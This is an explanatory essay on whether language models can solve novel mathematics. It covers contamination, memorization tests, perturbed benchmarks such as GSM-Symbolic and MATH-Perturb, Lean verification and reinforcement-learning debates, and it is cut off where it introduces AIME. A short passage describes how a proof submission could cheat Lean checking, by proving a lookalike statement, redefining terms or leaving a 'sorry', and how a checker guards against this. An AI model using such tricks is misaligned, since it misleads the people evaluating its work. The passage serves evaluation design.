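# Olympiad and research mathematics results as tests of the claim that AI cannot handle novelty

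## What skeptics claim, and how mathematics can test it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then be prompted to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When the models began to pass exams, skeptics objected that this proved little, because the training text contains a large share of what people have published, including exam solutions. In their view, a model retrieves a solution from its training data or slightly adapts one, and it fails when a problem is new.

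Mathematics is a good way to test whether AI can handle novelty, because a proof is more clearly right or wrong than an essay or a business plan. There is also often a record of when a problem became public, so we can say with some confidence whether its solution could have been in the training data. But "new" can mean different things. A contest problem written last week is new in one sense, even if many earlier problems were of the same kind. People who agree on what the models have solved can therefore still disagree about whether AI handles novelty, because they have different claims in mind.

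### How the models learn

Engineers first train a language model to predict text. They cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed the network a sequence of them, and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The network computes $p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$, the probability of the next token given the earlier ones, and training lowers the average of $-\log p$ over a vast body of text. The computer scientist Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls the result "n-gram models on steroids", after an older technique that predicts each word from the few words before it. This is a fair description of the training goal, but an old n-gram model could work from counts of exact word sequences, and almost no sequence of three thousand tokens ever occurs twice. A network that predicts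 well at that range has to generalize somehow, and the dispute is about how far it does.

Reasoning models go through a further stage of training by reward, called reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes many attempts at it, each with long working before the final answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives, say, one point for a match and nothing otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the working in successful attempts more probable and the working in failed ones less probable. Nobody has to write out a worked solution, and the model can come to use a line of working that appears nowhere in its training text if that working keeps earning points. The method needs problems whose answers a machine can check, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but mostly lacking in history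 and law.

A skeptic can interpret the same procedure differently. Practice on an enormous bank of problems is also how one would train a system to excel at matching problems to known types. Finding out whether the training has produced such a system requires tests on problems outside the bank.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a test problem, its solution or a close variant in a model's training data. Kambhampati compares it to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. When the question was new, the answer may have shown something about how a candidate thought. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model can take in far more of those lists than a person can.

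The simplest protection is to use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date its training text ends, and a solution that appeared later cannot have been in that text. Epoch AI (2026), the research group behind the benchmark, reported at the end of October that the latest published cutoff of any model it had evaluated was June 2026, earlier than any solution to the 68 conjectures.

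Checking dates does not rule out every way a solution could reach a model. A contest setter may unknowingly reinvent a problem from an old journal, where its solution is already in print. A model with web access can look up what its training text lacks, which Adamczewski and Bloom prevented by running their models in sealed containers with no network connection. Testers can also leak a secret problem by putting it to a commercial model, because this sends the problem to the company's servers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that one of their sets of unpublished puzzles carries some risk of leakage for this reason, and they report official competition scores on another set that has stayed fully private.

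### Answers, proofs and Lean

Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its inside into regions. When the points are placed to make as many regions as possible, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Someone could get the right answer for five points by doubling the answer for four, without a sound reason for doing so. Doubling again gives 32 for six points, but the correct answer is 31.

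A final-answer test, which marks only the number or expression at the end, gives the same credit to someone who gets the right answer by doubling as to someone who understands the regions. Most mathematical benchmarks take this form because it is cheap and objective, and a program can mark thousands of answers in a minute. In a proof test, experts mark the whole argument or a program checks it, and doubling alone earns nothing. Scores can fall sharply under this format. When experts marked full proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, no model scored above 5%. Marcus and Ernest Davis discuss this result in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*.

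Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs so that a computer can check every step, without a human marker. A small example is `theorem t : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`, which states that two plus two is four and proves it with `rfl`, meaning roughly "both sides compute to the same thing". Research proofs can run to thousands of lines, but Lean checks them the same way. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what came before.

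The kernel checks only what it receives, so a submitter could try to cheat by proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining a term until the conjecture becomes trivial, or leaving Lean's placeholder, `sorry`, where the hard step should go. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore send every submission through a separate checker called Comparator. It accepts a proof only if the statement is identical to their own copy, the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and the entire proof passes the kernel's check again from scratch.

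A proof that passes this check is correct, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Bloom reviewed by hand the benchmark statements that a program had translated into Lean. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a model may find a sound argument but run out of budget while proving a standard theorem that the argument needs and Lean's library lacks. Lean also cannot determine whether an idea is new.

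### The stored-solution claim

Skeptics who say that AI cannot handle novelty have meant at least four things. The versions below run from the strongest, which rules out the most and is the easiest to refute, to the weakest. The labels are added here for convenience; none of the skeptics uses them.

The stored-solution claim is that models succeed only on problems whose solutions were in their training data. One correct solution that could not have been guessed, to a problem whose solution nobody had written down, would refute it. High scores on old problems, however many, are compatible with the claim.

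The phrase "stochastic parrot" sounds like a claim that AI cannot handle novelty, but it was coined to make a point about meaning. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued that language pairs forms with meanings and that a model's training data contains only the forms. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, with the human reader supplying whatever sense there seems to be. Stitching can produce sequences that nobody has written before. In a conversation recorded in October 2024 and published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the interviewer said to Bender that the output is often novel. She answered that the word "stochastic" covers this, because the model is "parroting things back,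 but not verbatim".

No mathematics exam can test this claim as a thesis about meaning. The 2021 paper already allowed that a large model might pass tests of language understanding by manipulating form alone, so a pass would not count against the thesis. This is especially clear in mathematics, because a formal proof is the only kind of text whose validity depends entirely on form. Lean's kernel checks proofs without access to their meaning, and a system with no grasp of meaning could in principle prove many true theorems.

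One of Bender's remarks in the interview is easier to test. She said that a model always works from the likely next word, and that if the result happens to be true, "that's by chance". If she meant luck, a model that regularly produced long, correct proofs would refute her. She may instead have meant that nothing in the training aims at truth. That is a reasonable description of pure text prediction, but it fits reinforcement learning badly, because the reward there depends on the answer being right.

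Kambhampati does not hold the stored-solution claim either. He writes that language models "can't even guarantee memorizing complete answers" and have almost as much trouble with strict memorization as people do. So none of these skeptics clearly holds the strongest version of the claim. Any test still has to rule it out first, because many impressive scores came from problems with solutions online.

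### The template claim

In this version of the skeptics' claim, a model doesn't need to have seen a problem's solution. It matches the problem to a known type and fills in the details, so it fails on problems of an unfamiliar type. Similarly, a student who has practiced on a hundred quadratic equations can solve a new one without coming up with an idea of their own.

Kambhampati calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds a continuation word by word from probabilities, mixing and matching as it goes, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. He argues that the result can look like reasoning when the model has only found a pattern that usually goes with correct answers.

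His group tested this with Blocks World, a standard toy problem in which a program must plan how to restack blocks from one arrangement into another. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced correct plans about 30% of the time, more often than its predecessors. To find out whether the improvement came from planning or from better retrieval, the group disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the logical structure the same, and GPT-4's performance collapsed. The disguise didn't affect ordinary planning software, because that software doesn't rely on the names.

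The experiment is cleverly designed and gives a strong result about GPT-4, because it removes the cues a template-matcher would need but keeps everything a planner would need. Disguised names would slow a person down too, though a person could write out a dictionary and carry on. The essay appeared in March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so its experiments cannot show what reinforcement learning has added since. Kambhampati argues that fine-tuning a model on planning problems with their solutions only turns planning into a memory task. This argument applies less to reinforcement learning, which can work without the solutions.

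François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, reached a similar view through geometry. Models store words as points in a space with many dimensions, and in 2013 researchers at Google found that directions in such a space can carry meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman", for example, gives a point near "queen". Chollet's 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* proposes that a large model holds millions of much more complicated operations of this kind, which he calls vector programs. In his account, a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare contains a key, which selects the rewriting program, and two inputs, the poem and the name. The collection of programs is continuous, so a model can also run one that lies between two stored programs. You can therefore get out of the collection, in his words, "a lot more than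 you put into it", although some of the output will be wrong or meaningless.

This is already much weaker than the stored-solution claim. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the mechanism "memorize, fetch, apply" and wrote that it could reach any level of skill at any task given suitable training data, but could not adapt to novelty. He had designed ARC, a collection of colored-grid puzzles, to measure the difference between skill and the ability to adapt. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) set out the principle that "every test task should be novel", so that the score reflects understanding of a new task rather than skill at a familiar one. GPT-3 scored 0,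 and four years later GPT-4o scored 5%.

A correct solution would refute the template claim in mathematics if the problem fit no known type and required chaining methods in a new way. Solving a new contest problem of a familiar type would not refute it, although that would rule out recall of a stored solution. The claim's weakness is that "type" is loosely defined, so if critics can name a type for each problem after it is solved, no result can count against the claim. Fixing the type beforehand makes the claim testable, for instance by altering a known problem so that it looks the same but the standard method no longer works.

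### The recombination claim

In this version of the claim, models can combine known techniques in new ways but cannot go beyond them. Chollet publicly moved most of the way to this position in December 2024, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a non-public set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. In his ARC Prize post, he said that adapting to novelty requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program for each task. Language models had long had the first but lacked the second, and he wrote that "the o series of models fixes that."

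The post also qualifies the result. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. By the post's later estimate, the larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI later released a different model from the one tested. Chollet suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by some evaluator, but he described this as speculation. He still considered the score a real change and told readers that their intuitions about AI would need updating.

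By January 2026 Chollet was stressing a different limit. He and his colleagues wrote that AI could now reliably automate a kind of task if the training text covers the necessary knowledge and the task offers feedback that a machine can verify. They credited reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with what one has not prepared for, but held that the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. Their evidence included AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which others cite as proof that AI copes with novelty. Both readings are possible because the problems were new but textbooks cover the techniques for solving them.

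Later that year, after ARC Prize had launched a third version of its test, made up of small video games without instructions, Chollet sounded more critical. He said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". This seems to conflict with his statement that the o series had fixed the problem. Perhaps he thinks the models have the ability but quickly lose it where they have little relevant knowledge, as in a game unlike any other. If so, mathematics is close to the best case for the models, because it has an enormous written record and answers that can be rewarded in training. Success there would carry over only partly to fields that have neither.

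A proof would refute the recombination claim only if experts could not trace its central step to existing techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by "a small tweak of existing methods" that everybody had missed. They add that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old work.

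The same observation makes the claim less damning than it sounds. If much published research is recombination, a machine that could only recombine could still do much of it. A skeptic who used to say that AI only retrieves stored solutions, and now says that it only recombines known ideas, has conceded most of what mattered to people who hoped AI would stay out of their profession.

### The new-idea claim

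In the weakest version of the claim, models may settle open problems, even with new techniques, but they do not produce new concepts, theories or worthwhile questions. Chollet and colleagues come close to this view when they write that machines adaptable enough for "paradigm-shifting innovation" are still science fiction. In the same paper, they also expect AI to find novel results in fields where it has enough knowledge, so they evidently consider the two positions compatible.

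Solving problems from a list cannot refute this version of the claim, because a person wrote the list. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their own benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They also quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who reports that in his own work, discovering what the crucial intermediate statements should be is often much harder than proving them. The distinction between solving and finding is therefore not sharp, because a long proof contains many small discoveries of this kind, and a model that proved a hard theorem unaided would have had to make some. A definition, theory or question from an AI system would clearly count against the claim if mathematicians took it up because it helped them.

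Evidence of that sort takes a long time to appear. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the stages by which a result enters the subject: somebody proves it, others verify, explain and accept it, and finally it reaches the textbooks in its natural form, with what Tao calls the right proof rather than the first. The last stage is the slowest and needs broad agreement. An idea that an AI system produced in 2026 is very unlikely to reach the textbooks by the end of that year, whatever its merits, so the absence of such ideas from textbooks is weak evidence for the skeptics' claim.

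### Novelty as a matter of degree

The four versions set thresholds at four points on a continuous range. In his essay, Tao lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the things that announcements of AI results tend to leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom take up the phrase and describe a range that runs from reproducing a solution already in the literature toward applying or recombining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls.

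Tao had drawn up his own scale early in 2026, based on experience with the Erdős problems. These are hundreds of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind and that Bloom collects on a website. On Tao's scale, the more of the work the AI did, the less difficult or novel the solution was. Solutions AI found entirely on its own were short and largely followed a standard technique, and for many of them someone later found an earlier paper that proved a very similar result in a similar way. Next came AI modifications of existing solutions, such as extending a partial result to a full one. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came out of long exchanges between people and AI tools. The hard research papers were still mostly human work, with AI helping on code, references and pictures.

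That was a snapshot of one collection of problems at one moment, and by August Bloom was calling AI solutions to three famous problems from the same collection a watershed. The scale is still useful because, unlike headlines, it separates how new the mathematics is from how much of it the AI did.

It is easy to credit a model with work that a person did. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people watching it. Someone who knows the answer and keeps prompting a model until it agrees is likewise supplying the answer, perhaps without noticing. Software can also contribute to a result. Many results come from a harness, a program that runs one or more models repeatedly, for instance to propose, criticize and revise a proof. Chollet and colleagues verified one case in which a harness raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro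 on the second version of ARC from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Kambhampati recommends pairing a model that proposes ideas with an outside checker that guarantees correctness. A system that proves a theorem by sending repeated attempts to Lean is close to what he advised, so its success hardly refutes him.

### What each kind of evidence can test

One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that models cannot do something. A failure is much weaker evidence for such a claim, since the problem may have been too hard for anyone or the budget too small. But many of the skeptics' claims are about reliability, which a single success cannot establish. Testing those claims requires a success rate on problems chosen before the models tried them. Much of the public record does not provide one because, as Tao complains, people announce successes and keep quiet about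 failures.

| Kind of evidence | Versions it can test | What could still explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that alter known problems or control the training data | Stored-solution, template | A wider template that also covers the altered problem |
| Fresh contests marked on the final answer | Stored-solution; template in part | An old variant of the problem, or a good guess |
| Fresh contests marked on full proofs | Stored-solution, template | Training on contest problems that need the same techniques |
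| Secret benchmarks with checkable answers | Stored-solution; template in part | A leak, or a shortcut to the answer |
| Unpublished research problems marked by experts | Stored-solution, template; recombination in part | A similar argument in a published paper |
| Open problems chosen in advance | Stored-solution, template; recombination in part | A small change to a known method |
| Single famous open problems | Stored-solution, template; recombination in part | Human help that nobody disclosed |
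| Expert readings of the proofs | Recombination, new-idea | An older source that the readers did not know |

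## Experiments that alter known problems or control the training data

Researchers test for memorization by scoring a model on well-known problems and then on altered versions of equal difficulty. For example, if they change the distance in a textbook problem about a train from 120 miles to 150, a memorized answer will be wrong, but a model that can do the calculation can still solve it. If the score falls on the altered versions, the model probably owed part of its first score to having seen the original problems in training.

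A lower score on altered problems is weaker evidence of memorization if the altered problems are harder than the originals. New numbers can make the arithmetic longer or spoil a shortcut, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that they also change the problem's mathematical constraints. An extra sentence can distract a solver who has memorized nothing, and rewording can make a clear question ambiguous. Chance can also change the score, since each question on a 100-question test is worth one percentage point. Attributing a drop to memorization therefore requires considering whether a person who had seen neither version would also have done worse on the altered one.

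### New problems of the same difficulty

The cleanest of these experiments used new problems instead of altering old ones. OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, in 2021, and by 2024 the top models were scoring above 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after further checks and after the researchers matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

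To check whether the new problems matched GSM8K, the researchers paid people for picking out the one new problem shown with four from GSM8K. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones in the same time, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst models still did about 8% worse on the new set. Models from the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, whereas the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dropped little or not at all. But even the models with large drops solved many problems they could not have seen. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new set, which is enough to refute the claim that models solve school arithmetic problems only by recalling stored solutions.

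Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact wording of the GSM8K test questions, assuming that a model assigns more to text it trained on. Models that assigned more probability to the questions tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. The Llemma models' developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training text, yet those models' scores hardly dropped. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company probably didn't keep test questions away from that model alone, so the researchers lean toward the explanation that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test.

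### New names and numbers

Turning each old problem into a template takes less work. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 GSM8K problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, added conditions to keep the answers sensible, and generated 50 versions of each problem with the same solution steps.

Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical altered set. The score of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5% and o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers.

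The statistical significance of the drops is disputed. *GSM-Symbolic*, written mostly by Apple researchers, treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact and found that, for most models, the 50 scores on altered versions differed from it. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original score is also a sample and therefore uncertain, and an appendix to *GSM-Symbolic* acknowledges that the drops are not statistically significant under their test. It still seems suggestive that the scores of 21 of 25 models moved in the same direction, but all 25 took the same 100 questions, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

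*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a much harder source, the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. In one problem from 2011, contestants had to count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the last point of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. In the variation, the coordinates run to 4,680, and the same argument gives 23,398. On 100 problems of this sort, o1-preview's score fell from 51% to 43%, GPT-4o's from 30% to 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 28% to 27%. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 19.6 points for o1-preview, which does not match the paper's table of results.

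Only 37 of the 100 variations change a constant. The other 63 rename the variables, with some rewording, and keep the answer. A model that had memorized the answer and still recognized the problem would get these 63 right, so the set can miss some memorization.

Gulati and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a model by training it on the original problems. Its score on them rose from 23% to 80%, while its score on the variations rose from 12% to 33%. Heavy contamination thus left a weak model with a gap of 47 points. The gaps for o1-preview and GPT-4o are much smaller, at 8 points, but a contaminated strong model could also have a small gap if it can solve the variations without having seen them.

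### The gap in 2026

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic with newer models, up to GPT-5.1. The average drop was 2.4 points. Grok 3 dropped 0.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.9, GPT-5 with medium reasoning 1.3, and the older Llama 3.1 405B 3.4. Paraphrasing the original problems without changing any facts lowered scores by 1.2 points on average, so even this small drop may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

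The gap was already small for the strongest models in 2024, so it would be wrong to say that it has closed since then. The large drops in 2024 were among small open models, which the new study did not retest. The study also did not include any models released in 2026.

The study's own variants produced larger drops. These variants change a problem's story, turning a plague into a rumor, for example, but keep the numbers and the answer. Scores fell by 4 points on average for rewritten GSM8K problems, and by 13.5 on rewrites of problems that another team had already altered. These drops are poor evidence of memorization because the procedure removed easy variants, which itself lowers scores. A variant that all three reference models solved stayed in the set only if it met an additional condition on its similarity to the original.

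Reviewers found a more direct sign of memorization during quality control. In some faulty variants, changed numbers had made the original answer wrong, but models sometimes gave it anyway. The age of a test also seemed to matter. When Singh and colleagues rewrote questions from other benchmarks, scores fell by 5% on one from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. This pattern would fit models remembering older tests better, though the three benchmarks differ in much besides age.

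### Changes that break the method

All these alterations leave the solution method unchanged, so they mainly test the stored-solution claim. Testing the template claim requires changes that make the usual method fail.

Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to this by adding a sentence that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems with such a sentence, o1-preview scored 77.4%, compared with 92.7% without it. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18%. Seeing eight solved versions of the same question first did not help most of the models tested further.

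The researchers conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. A more charitable explanation is that school problems rarely contain useless facts, so a reader may assume that whoever mentioned the small kiwis wanted them left out of the count. Scores for schoolchildren on the same questions would help to decide between the two explanations. But the second explanation does not cover every error. When another problem asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview subtracted the 10%.

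*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of change more carefully. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a popular collection from American high-school contests, and wrote two variants of each. Both variants differ from the original by only a few words, but the original method solves only the first.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table and someone picks three of them at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? The three are consecutive in 10 of the 120 possible selections, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be consecutive, but the person in the middle seat must also present second, which happens a third of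 the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned correctly that the three must be consecutive but then answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

These are some of the scores that Huang and colleagues report, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | Method still works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
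| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath, an open model specialized in mathematics, is a clear case of recall. On problems from MATH's training set, it scored 32.3% on the originals and 7.3% on easy variants of them. On problems from the test set, it did about as badly on the originals as on the variants. The reasoning models are very different. The score of o1-mini dropped only on variants where the old method no longer worked, by 16 points.

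Those 16 points are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, the second kind of variant is also more difficult. To break a method, the students often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large to check every case. The researchers therefore read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorized methods or assumptions, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Samples of 20 give only rough estimates, but they suggest that ordinary difficulty caused more than half of the errors. o1-mini also did not repeat memorized assumptions consistently. On one problem that originally required every solution but now required only the smallest, it listed them all in 5 of 20 attempts and answered correctly in the other 15.

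After seeing the original problem and its solution, large models solved many altered problems that they had missed without this example. But they also missed a similar number that they had solved before, apparently because the example misled them.

For the template claim, o1-mini's accuracy after the drop matters more than the drop itself. It solved more than three quarters of the problems that people had written so that the familiar method would fail. A system limited to the old templates should have done far worse. However, o1-mini may also have had templates for the new versions, which is possible with high-school material.

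### Asking a model to finish the question

A more direct test for memorization is to show a model the beginning of a benchmark problem and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", one model completed the question exactly as in the benchmark, asking for how many n the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same words, made up a different question.

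The test used MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly. It completed a fifth of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest, and none from the 2025 AIME.

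Qwen could not have guessed the second half of so many questions word for word, so the test problems must have been in its training data. This does not show that Qwen can solve only problems it has seen, and the researchers note that it also did well on complete problems from the newer tests. A model's failure to complete a question is weaker evidence that the problem was not in its training data, because the model may have trained on a translation or paraphrase and be unable to recite the original.

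Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, and so contained no information about mathematics. The discovery helped to explain this result. Wu and colleagues trace part of the effect to a limit in the training method that keeps each update from moving a token's probability too far, say to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 times its old value. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards have little net effect. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit ever applies, so the token's probability tends to drift upward. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs to which the model already gives high probability, including memorized answers on a contaminated test.

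To check this, they generated random arithmetic expressions, with fractions, squares and cubes, that nobody could have seen before. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards brought no reliable gain and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model something on problems it hasn't seen, but a rising score on an old benchmark doesn't prove that the model has learned anything.

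### Training on some problems and testing on others

Researchers who control the training problems can test how far a model generalizes beyond them. *GSM-Symbolic* reports a small experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 school math problems with one additional clause each. The model became slightly better at other problems with one additional clause and worse at problems with two.

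Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed *OMEGA* around the same question. Programs generate its problems from templates in fields such as algebra, geometry and number theory, so the researchers know which skills each problem needs. They trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on some families of problems and then tested them in three ways. The first test used more complex problems from the same families, which for matrix problems would mean larger matrices. The second used problems that required combining two skills the models had learned separately. The third used problems on which the familiar approach worked badly or not at all, so the models had to find another. Training helped clearly with more complex problems, much less with combinations, and hardly at all when the problem needed a new approach.

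This is the best experimental support for the template claim, since the researchers chose the types before testing. But the experiment used small models and modest training runs. A model trained on a few families of problems may fail to combine them where one trained on thousands would succeed. The experiment shows that this amount of training was not enough, but it does not establish a limit on the method.

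### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

*OMEGA* leaves open whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Researchers usually approach this through a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

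and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 5%. Afterward it always solves the first and never the second, so its pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 50%. With 64 attempts, the earlier model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 96% chance of solving the second, so its pass@64 is about 98%. The trained model's pass@64 is still 50% because, although it has become more reliable on the first problem, it can no longer solve the second.

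In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The base models also already gave a fair probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions within its existing range and can even narrow that range, whereas training on solutions written by a stronger model could widen it. Most of the models they tested had between 7 and 32 billion weights.

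One objection is that a final-answer test becomes too lenient when a model has hundreds of attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 blind guesses have a 23% chance of hitting it. Yue and colleagues examined some of the base models' rare successes by hand and found sound working in most of them, so luck cannot explain all of them. Wen and colleagues (2025) pursued the objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by counting an attempt only if its working was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent contest problems, however many attempts both had.

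Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, on logic puzzles, programming and science as well as mathematics. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many times it tried. Gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe appeared again on some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong.

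The random arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues also produced mixed results. They gave partial credit for close answers because the correct ones ran to many decimal places. They then compared each trained model with the best of 16 attempts by the same model before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its earlier best, but Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way, did not. The outcome evidently depends on what the model can already do and on how long and how broadly it is trained, so neither camp's results establish a general law about reinforcement learning.

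The dispute also matters less for novelty than it may seem. Even if the base model could already find a solution once in 500 attempts, it may have put the steps together itself without having seen the solution in its training text. That success rate is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right, for example by checking them all with a program such as Lean.

### Large models and small ones

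How well the skeptics' claims fit a model depends heavily on its size and date. Memorization clearly inflated the scores of many open models with up to about 13 billion weights, and the completion test showed that one of them could reproduce the questions from memory. In the same experiments, the largest models' scores dropped by a few points at most on school arithmetic and by up to 8 points on Putnam problems. But even for the small models, none of these experiments supports the full stored-solution claim, since Phi-2 could solve problems written after it was trained.

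The template claim holds up better. *OMEGA* supports it for small models after limited training, and the errors in *MATH-Perturb* show that the first reasoning models sometimes applied a familiar method where it no longer worked. The 2026 experiment cannot show whether later models still do this as often, because its variants can still be solved by the original method. Outsiders also cannot repeat the training experiments on the leading commercial models, because the developers do not publish the training data. The practical alternative for those models is to wait for new problems and test the models on them before the solutions spread.

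## Fresh contests marked on the final answer: AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a contest for strong high-school students in North America. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II. Each has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Students qualify through an easier contest, and the best go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where they write proofs. Under the contest manual, MAA (2008), the score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong ones.

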